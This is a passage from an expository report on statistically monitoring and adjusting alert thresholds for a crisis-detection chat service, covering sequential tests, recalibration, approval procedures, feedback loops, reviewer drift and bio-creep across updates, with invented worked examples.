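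Unlabelled cases can help when labels are scarce. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) estimates what the missing labels would have contributed, which makes the threshold less dependent on a few labelled cases. The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same source, so it would not correct a sample drawn only from flagged conversations.

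### Checking repeatedly without being fooled

A test with a 5% chance of a false signal is reasonable if the operators run it once. If they run it every month on new data, the chance of at least one false signal in a year is 46%. Adding each month's data to the earlier data doesn't solve the problem, because operators who keep checking until an ordinary test gives a significant result will eventually get one, even if nothing has changed.

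Sequential tests stay valid however often the operators check the results. One kind works like a series of bets. The operators start with one point and bet against the claim that the detector misses at most 10% of emergencies. For each emergency in a representative sample, they multiply their points by 2 if the detector missed it and by 8/9 if the detector caught it. If the true miss rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the points don't tend to grow, and the chance that they *ever* reach 20 is at most one in 20.

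After 40 emergencies with ten misses, the operators would have about 30 points and could conclude that the miss rate was too high. With nine misses, they would have only 13 points. An ordinary test planned for exactly 40 emergencies would need only eight misses. The operators need two more because they can check the results at any time. If the true miss rate had risen to 20%, they would need about 70 emergencies on average to reach 20 points.

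Xu uses this kind of evidence to choose between remedies. One test checks for a change in the overall level of early repayments, and another checks for a weaker link between scores and repayment. From 2016 to 2025, the evidence for a change in level first passed 20 in January 2018, but the evidence for a weaker link never did. That pattern calls for recalibration. A more sensitive test, which compares estimates starting in different months, found changes in the link. But it has a weaker guarantee against false signals, limiting them to at most one every 20 months on average when nothing has changed.

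Several methods test specifically for harmful changes. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that raises an alarm once a system's error rate is clearly higher than it was before launch. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that this matters because a harmless change in the data should not trigger a costly intervention. During exam season, for example, students might write to the chat service about stress much more often without the detector making more mistakes. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tests each candidate threshold separately, so operators can see which ones still appear to be within the limit.

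### Letting the scores correct themselves

Software can also recalibrate after every labelled case. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) start by assuming that the original scores need little or no correction. Each new outcome shifts the correction slightly, and the shift is larger when outcomes consistently disagree with the scores. A stronger initial assumption makes the system slower to change.

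Updating a model can go wrong in two ways, each measured by a type of regret. Type I regret is how much worse the updated model does, on average, than the original would have done, and it grows when the system updates too readily. Type II regret is how far the updated model falls short of the best series of corrections in hindsight, and it grows when the system reacts too slowly. Operators can set a limit on Type I regret in advance, such as 5% of the original model's average error, and the limit holds even if the data change in unexpected ways.

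Feng and colleagues tested the method on 108,002 hospital admissions, predicting which patients would be diagnosed with COPD, a chronic lung disease. Diagnoses became less common over time, so the original model increasingly overestimated risk. Continual recalibration reduced a measure of calibration error from 1.53 to 0.69, and a version designed for occasional changes reduced it to 0.45. As expected, ranking barely improved, with the AUC rising from 0.904 to 0.906 or 0.907. The AUC reached about 0.925 when the system could also use a model that the researchers regularly retrained.

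The guarantee covers the average over the whole period, so the updated model can be worse than the original for a while. It also doesn't protect each group separately. In a simulation with a minority group that made up 20% of patients, a single correction for everyone left the minority's scores much less accurate than the majority's. The most serious obstacle for the chat service is that the method needs unbiased outcomes. The service has these only for scores above 1%, where reviewers read everything. The software could safely propose corrections to those scores, but people should approve them.

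### A procedure for changing the threshold

Operators should write down what counts as enough evidence before they see the data, because otherwise they can justify almost any change. These invented settings are for the chat service's human review threshold, which is currently 1%.

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Limit on misses | At most 15% of emergencies score below the threshold |
| Limit on false alarms | At least 1% of the conversations just above the threshold are emergencies, with no more than 12,000 flags a week |
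| Minimum evidence | 20 points on a sequential test, or a documented change in costs or staffing |
| Largest step | One-fifth more or one-fifth fewer flags |
| Silent trial | Four weeks |
| Record | Date, old and new settings, detector version, evidence, expected effects and who approved the change |
| Way back | Staff on duty can restore the old settings within an hour |

The two limits stop the operators from fixing one error by ignoring the other. After a run of misses, they could lower the threshold, but 12,000 flags a week would already need 50 full-time reviewers. If the miss rate is too high and the service has reached its limit on false alarms, the operators can't lower the threshold and have to improve the detector or justify a larger review team.

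The limit on step size is expressed in flags because a small change in the threshold can affect thousands of conversations if many scores are close to it. If recalibration would remove 3,500 of the current 10,890 flags, the operators would have to do it in two steps. This delays a correct change but limits the harm if the evidence was misleading. The operators should allow a larger step when repairing a known fault. They should also compare each new setting with the original one, because small steps can add up.

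During the silent trial, the software records what the new threshold would have flagged while the old one stays in use. *Before Sepsis Strikes* explains that such a trial can test live data, workload and accuracy before a system affects care. Four weeks would give the chat service a good estimate of the number of flags but a poor estimate of rare misses. The breast screening trial included 9,266 women but only 73 cancers, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking a single subgroup would take 150 to 200 cancers. If a silent trial of a lower threshold flags someone in current danger, the service should help that person, even though the trial would then affect care.

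The record should let someone reconstruct what the system was doing on any date. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends keeping a locked version of the model for each release and re-evaluating its claimed performance whenever a threshold changes. For the chat service, a claim of 90% sensitivity would no longer be valid once the threshold moved. Restoring the previous threshold also needs testing, since a team that has never done it may not manage it in an hour.

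### Approval in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar system for medical devices that use AI. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. If the FDA authorizes the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application.

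The chat service's procedure is much like the FDA's approach. Its limits and step size define the permitted changes, its evidence rule and silent trial provide a way to test them, and its record includes the expected effects. The FDA's approach adds an outside reviewer who sees the plan before the manufacturer has a particular result to defend. A chat service could get some of this benefit by publishing its rules or having independent clinicians approve them. It should also treat some changes as too large for the procedure. If the operators redefined an emergency, or began sending the police where they used to notify a friend, they would need a new evaluation and new estimates of the harm from each type of error.

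### When one grave miss is enough

Rare disasters may never provide enough data for a statistical test. If a service had five deaths after missed emergencies one year and ten the next, there would be a 15% chance of a rise at least that lopsided even if the underlying risk had not changed. Operators who waited for statistical proof could let a serious problem continue for years.

A single death is very weak evidence of whether the threshold is right. A service that misses 100 emergencies a week will eventually miss one that ends in a death, even if its threshold is the best available. If the operators lowered the threshold after each death, they would keep adding false alarms without learning whether the changes helped.

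A single case can reveal the cause of an error. If a software update stopped the detector from reading messages in Spanish, one missed emergency justifies repairing it immediately, because the same fault will affect every similar conversation. Japan's weather agency repaired its software after one false magnitude 9.9 warning. After a missed emergency, the operators should first rerun the conversation to find out where the process failed. If the detector flagged the conversation but a reviewer dismissed it, or the notice never reached the user's friend, a lower threshold would not have helped.

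If the cause is plausible but uncertain, a narrow temporary measure is better than a new threshold for everyone. Suppose the missed user wrote in a slang that the detector seems to handle poorly. The service could send all conversations containing that slang to reviewers for a month, at 500 a week. With the costs used earlier, this is worthwhile if at least five in every 500 are real emergencies. If reviewers read the first 330 and find none, the operators can be 95% confident that the rate is below that level, and they can stop. If reviewers find several, the operators can use them to start a training set.

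Any measure taken in response to a single miss should be mild as well as narrow. One miss can justify extra reviews or helpline banners, but not sending police on weaker evidence.

A grave false alarm deserves the same response. If officers shoot someone after a mistaken referral, the operators should suspend similar referrals while they investigate, without waiting for a second case. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting such stopping points in advance and suspending a system temporarily when safety is threatened. Operators who agree on stopping points early are less likely to overreact after a disaster.

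## Preventing drift over repeated updates

The procedure for changing a threshold tests one update at a time, so the threshold can end up far from where its operators meant to put it even if every update passes. Drift is a gradual change in what a threshold does in practice, and it can come from the world, the detector or the operators.

Operators who compare each month only with the one before may never notice a gradual drift. Suppose the odds of an emergency at every score in the chat service fall by 2% a month. Among flags scoring 4% to 6%, reviewers would find about 217 emergencies one month and 213 the next, but chance alone often moves that count by 20. After three years the odds would have halved, and a score of 5% would mean a risk of about 2.5%.

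### Users, patients and software change

The first wave of COVID-19 changed sepsis alert patterns so much that one hospital switched its alerts off for a time, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A change like that is hard for staff to miss. A chat service is more likely to face slow changes, such as a growing share of teenage users, or silent ones, such as a faulty app update.

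The usual sign of drift is a change in the number of flags or their precision when nobody has changed the threshold. Operators can look for the cause by running the same few thousand test conversations through the live system every week. If a conversation gets a different score, the software has changed and someone should repair it. If the scores are identical but flags have risen, the users have probably changed, and the operators may need to recalibrate or retrain. The test conversations can be invented, because they only have to reveal software changes. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier helps to separate lasting changes from seasonal ones, such as those around exams.

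### Success that looks like a false alarm

Suppose a hospital sends an alert when a patient's predicted risk of deterioration reaches 12%, and 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk if nobody intervenes. Staff respond to all of them and prevent half of the 200 expected deteriorations. The records now show 100 deteriorations among 1,000 flagged patients, so a model retrained on those records estimates a 10% risk for similar patients. The next 1,000 patients fall below the threshold and receive no response, and 200 of them deteriorate. Retraining again on the new records would bring the alerts back.

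Lenert and colleagues (2019) conclude that the better a model and the response to it work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of the problem by simulating the use of such models on records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. If the chat detector lost even 9%, its weekly false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 100,000.

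One model can also make the data less reliable for training another. In simulations where a hospital introduced a model to predict kidney injury and then built a new one to predict death, the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. The real effect depends on how much the response helps, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

An alert can also err in the opposite direction, by causing an outcome that appears to confirm it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. Without ECMO the patient dies, and the next version of the model predicts even lower survival for such patients.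 A chat service could make the same mistake if it counted later distress as confirmation of an alert, since an unnecessary police visit can cause distress.

Accuracy after launch is therefore a poor guide to whether an alert helps. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple case with two groups of patients. If nobody had the treatment before and the model directs it to high-risk patients, a falling AUC means the model helped and a rising one means it did harm. If everyone had the treatment before and the model now limits it to high-risk patients, the reverse is true. They also prove that if a model's probabilities match outcomes both before and after people start acting on it, acting on it changed nothing, so stable calibration against outcomes can be a sign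 that an alert is useless.

Operators can tell success from ordinary drift by comparing outcomes above and below the threshold. If the response works, bad outcomes become rarer only above the threshold, where staff act, whereas a change in the patients usually makes them rarer below it too. This comparison requires the hospital to record who had an alert and what staff did next. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends tracking everyone whose care a prediction affected. Lenert and colleagues would go further and include the treatment in the model.

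The chat service has some protection because its clinicians label the danger the user was in during the conversation, regardless of what happened later. But they read the whole conversation, so if a helpline banner calms a user down, they may conclude from the later messages that there was no emergency. The clinicians should label the conversation using only the messages before the first offer of help, and then read the rest.

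### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct way to learn what an alert achieves is to have software randomly withhold a few alerts from staff when cases reach the threshold. Developers can then see how similar people fare without an alert, and they can collect outcomes that the alert has not altered.

Withholding is easiest to justify close to the threshold, where acting and not acting have nearly equal expected value. For a notice to a chosen contact, withholding at a probability p gives up 19p − (1 − p) = 20p − 1 units of good, which is zero at 5%, 0.2 at 6% and 9 at 50%. Withholding 1,000 notices at 6% would lose the good that about 11 correct notices would do, compared with 474 at 50%.

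Those are averages, but among 1,000 people at 6% risk, about 60 are in real danger, and the whole loss falls on them. An operator should withhold alerts only if it doesn't know whether they help, keeps milder help such as a helpline banner in place, and leaves staff free to act on their own judgment. An independent ethics committee should approve the plan and decide in advance when to stop it. The chat service could also ask users for permission when they choose a contact.

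Whether a test is justified also depends on what the operator already knows. Hiding sepsis alerts from some wards was reasonable before the SCREEN trial, but a similar hospital would struggle to justify it now that there is evidence that the alerts save lives. Refusing to test can lead to deaths too, as the defibrillator trial showed.

Even if the method is ethical, it may require too many people to be practical. A hospital would need about 2,500 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of a significant result if deteriorations fell from 8% to 6%. For the chat service, suppose that 6% of users in the study are in real danger, one in ten of those would attempt suicide without a notice, and a notice prevents one in five of these attempts. The service would need about 58,000 people in each group and a way to learn about the attempts. That is far too much risk and effort for one estimate,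 so the service would have to study a more common outcome, such as whether users in danger speak to someone they trust within a day.

Several substitutes leave nobody out on purpose for long:

- A hospital can introduce alerts ward by ward in random order, as in the SCREEN trial.
- It can compare patients just above and just below the threshold, as the Stanford study did.
- It can assign people at random to two kinds of help, for example a call from a nurse or a visit.
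- It can keep the records from the silent trial as a comparison.

Statistical methods can also estimate what would have happened without treatment. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* explains that these methods are needed because a model should ideally learn from untreated patients, but doctors choose whom to treat partly by their risk. The estimate will be wrong if doctors acted on something nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looked.

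### Reviewers change their standards

Experiments on how people judge rare things have found two opposite effects. In the first, people widen the category. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students whose share stayed at 50% did not change how they judged the dots.

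People widened their definition of blue as blue dots became rarer, even when they were told that the dots would become rarer, asked to be consistent, or offered $10 for being among the five most consistent. They narrowed the definition when blue dots became more common. People also saw more threat in ambiguous faces as threatening faces became rare, and rejected more of the ethically ambiguous research proposals as unethical ones became rare.

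The other effect is that people miss targets more often when those targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%. Very rare targets can be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a search game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

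Experts also miss more cases when cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed a much smaller share.

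Feedback explains much of the conflict. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with 51 people, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. As blue dots grew rare, people became stricter about calling a dot blue when they were told after each answer whether it was right, but the same people became looser without that feedback. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed in either case.

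The likely reason is that people notice different things. Those who learn the right answers see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less often. Without feedback, people notice only that they keep saying "no", suspect they are missing something, and say "yes" more often. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the same split when people searched for a letter T among Ls, with more missed rare targets when they got feedback and more false alarms when they didn't.

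The widening effect is the less dependable of the two. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. When abnormal cells were rare, both groups became stricter with feedback, though the professionals less so, but neither group clearly became looser without it. Reviewing earlier work, they also report that people can become stricter without feedback if they already know that targets are rare.

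Both effects could therefore occur in the chat service's review team. Reviewers of flagged conversations seldom learn whether they were right, so they may gradually widen their idea of an emergency. Those who read the random sample of unflagged conversations know that almost none are emergencies, so they may miss the few that are. The feedback that does arrive is also lopsided, because a friend may complain about a mistaken notice, but the service rarely hears about an emergency that a reviewer dismissed.

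Widening can hide a real improvement. Suppose the emergencies among the service's weekly flags fall from 900 to 450, while reviewers loosen their standard and their specificity drops from 95% to 91%. They would confirm about 1,280 conversations a week, up from about 1,265. The operators would think nothing had changed, although the share of confirmed cases that were real emergencies had fallen from 60% to 30%.

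### A fixed set of old cases

To detect such a shift, the operators could have reviewers relabel the same 200 old conversations every quarter without knowing which ones they are. These conversations should be ambiguous, because a change in reviewers' standards is unlikely to change the label on an obvious case. The operators only need to see whether the labels change, so they don't need to know the right label for each conversation.

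The mammogram study shows how to keep the test blind. If the old conversations enter the normal queue a few at a time, reviewers can't easily spot them and the share of emergencies hardly changes. Suppose at the next review, 30 of the 200 labels change from "no emergency" to "emergency" and 10 change the other way. If reviewers' standards had not changed, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 450 reviews.

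Reviewers may remember a striking conversation, so different people should read it each time. The language in the conversations will also become dated, so the operators should add a new batch each year. They should keep the old batches separate, because mixing them with new ones will make the measure drift. Because the set requires keeping private conversations for years, it should include only those whose users have agreed to this.

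Planted cases are better for measuring a shift than for correcting it. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted extra test images into a simulated screening task and found that people's standards shifted, but found no convincing evidence that people told tumors from healthy tissue better than under double screening. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and working in pairs. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

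Some misses come from haste, since people in one laboratory search caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Others come from boredom. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. An undo button and shorter shifts on the random sample are therefore worth trying, and the fixed set can show whether they help.

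Replacing the reviewers with software might not stop the standard from drifting. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on examples in which one category became rare. When they tested it on a similar mixture, it recognized only 61% of the rare category. A modern language model is very different, and its standard won't change until someone updates the model, but each update could make the standard stricter or looser. The model should therefore label the fixed set too.

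### Small losses add up

Drug regulators worry that if each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, then after several rounds of trials the newest drug may be much worse than the first. Researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) showed how it can happen to software.

In their simulation, an update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and made the other no more than five percentage points worse. A developer proposed a series of updates that each made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. Each update meets the rule on its own, but after two of them, both measures are 1.25 points lower than at the start. After 20 such updates, a detector that began with 90% on both measures would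 have 77.5% on both.

When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the version in use, this kind of decline happened consistently. If the regulator instead compares updates only with the original version, a detector that has become much better than the original can lose nearly all of its gains and still pass. This rule gave the worst results of all in the simulation where updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better.

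Feng and colleagues' solution is to compare each update with every version the regulator has approved so far, and to limit the number of bad approvals expected over a period. This controlled the decline without blocking many good updates. However, the rule that compared updates only with the current version gave the best average performance when the quality of updates rose and fell. The guarantee also assumes a constant population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such error limits can fail when the data change over time.

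The chat service therefore needs to keep old versions in working order. Before each update, the operators should run the new version, the current one, the launch version and the best version since launch on the same recent conversations, and compare the new version with each of the others. They can't use last year's published accuracy instead, because last year's users were different. If the service consistently performs worse than an older version, that is the sign of bio-creep.

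The permitted loss also has to suit the base rate. In the chat service, a five-point margin on specificity would allow about 50,000 extra false alarms a week. The operators should set the margin as a number of cases, such as 200 extra false alarms, and measure it against the best earlier version so that it doesn't reset with every update.

### A lower threshold after every tragedy

Missed emergencies usually make the news more often than false alarms, so an organization that reconsiders its threshold only after bad news will have more occasions to lower it than to raise it.

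Suppose the chat service notifies contacts without human review at a threshold of 5%, which is the best setting if a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that one missed emergency in 15,000 becomes a news story, and that the operators lower the threshold by one percentage point after each story. The table divides the service's lower-scoring flags into narrower bands. The numbers in the table are invented.

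| Stories so far | Threshold | Correct notices per week | Mistaken notices per week | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 720 | 3,170 | +553 |
| 1 | 4% | 756 | 3,934 | +549 |
| 2 | 3% | 797 | 5,093 | +529 |
| 3 | 2% | 843 | 6,947 | +477 |
| 4 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | +374 |

Each step is easy to defend. The first reaches 36 more people in danger every week and barely reduces net benefit. But the losses grow, and after four steps the service has tripled its mistaken notices and lost a third of its net benefit. On average this would take about five and a half years, long enough for most of the people who chose 5% to have left. The service would still miss 100 emergencies a week, so it could expect another story about every three years.

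OpenAI lowered thresholds around the time of the Tumbler Ridge attack, and Taiwan did so after the Hualien earthquake. Either change may well have been right, and two cases can't show how common one-way lowering is. Operators can also face pressure to raise thresholds when false alarms are the more visible error, as they were for the US forecasters who made tornado warnings harder to trigger. If every entry in the operators' record of changes moves the threshold in the same direction and cites an incident, the operators are probably reacting to publicity.

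An emergency change could expire after 30 days unless the review data support keeping it. Those who want to keep the change would then have to justify it, and nobody would have to argue publicly for raising a threshold after a death. A month is long enough to identify the most harmful changes. Lowering the threshold from 2% to 1% adds 3,100 notices a week, of which 155 would have to be correct to justify the change, but reviewers who checked them would find only about 57. Reviewers would need longer to judge a change from 5% to 4%, but keeping or reversing that change would do little harm.

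The operators also need equivalent rules for raising and lowering the threshold. They could lower the notice threshold if more than 6% of the conversations just below it turn out to be emergencies, and raise it if fewer than 4% of those just above it do. Both changes should require equally strong evidence from a sequential test.

Lowering the threshold should be no easier than raising it, because the 19 to 1 ratio already accounts for a miss being worse than a false alarm. If a death persuades the operators that the ratio gives misses too little weight, they should revise it openly and recalculate the threshold.

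### Checking in quiet periods

Operators tend to review conversations most closely just after something has gone wrong. These reviews are a poor baseline because reviewers are unusually alert and users may be writing about the same event. They also cover too few weeks. If the chat service read its 2,000 low-scoring conversations a week only during the eight weeks after an incident, it would have about a 60% chance of finding no deep misses all year.

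The checks therefore need dates of their own. This invented calendar assumes ten minutes for each reading.

| When | Check | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Every week, with or without an incident | Read 4,000 unflagged conversations, half from the near-miss band and half from lower scores | About 670 hours |
| Every quarter | Have three reviewers label each of the 200 conversations in the fixed set | 100 hours |
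| Every quarter | Decide whether to raise, lower or keep each threshold, after reading equal numbers of misses and false alarms | 10 hours for 60 cases |
| Before every update | Run the launch, best and current versions beside the new one | None, if they share recent labels |
| 30 days after an emergency change | Restore the old setting unless the evidence supports the new one | None beyond normal review |

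The weekly sample takes the equivalent of about 17 full-time reviewers, so it will be the first thing managers want to cut after a calm year. If they have to save money, they should read fewer conversations every week instead of stopping until the next incident. A smaller sample widens the margin of error, but operators can't tell when a change began if there is a gap in the record.
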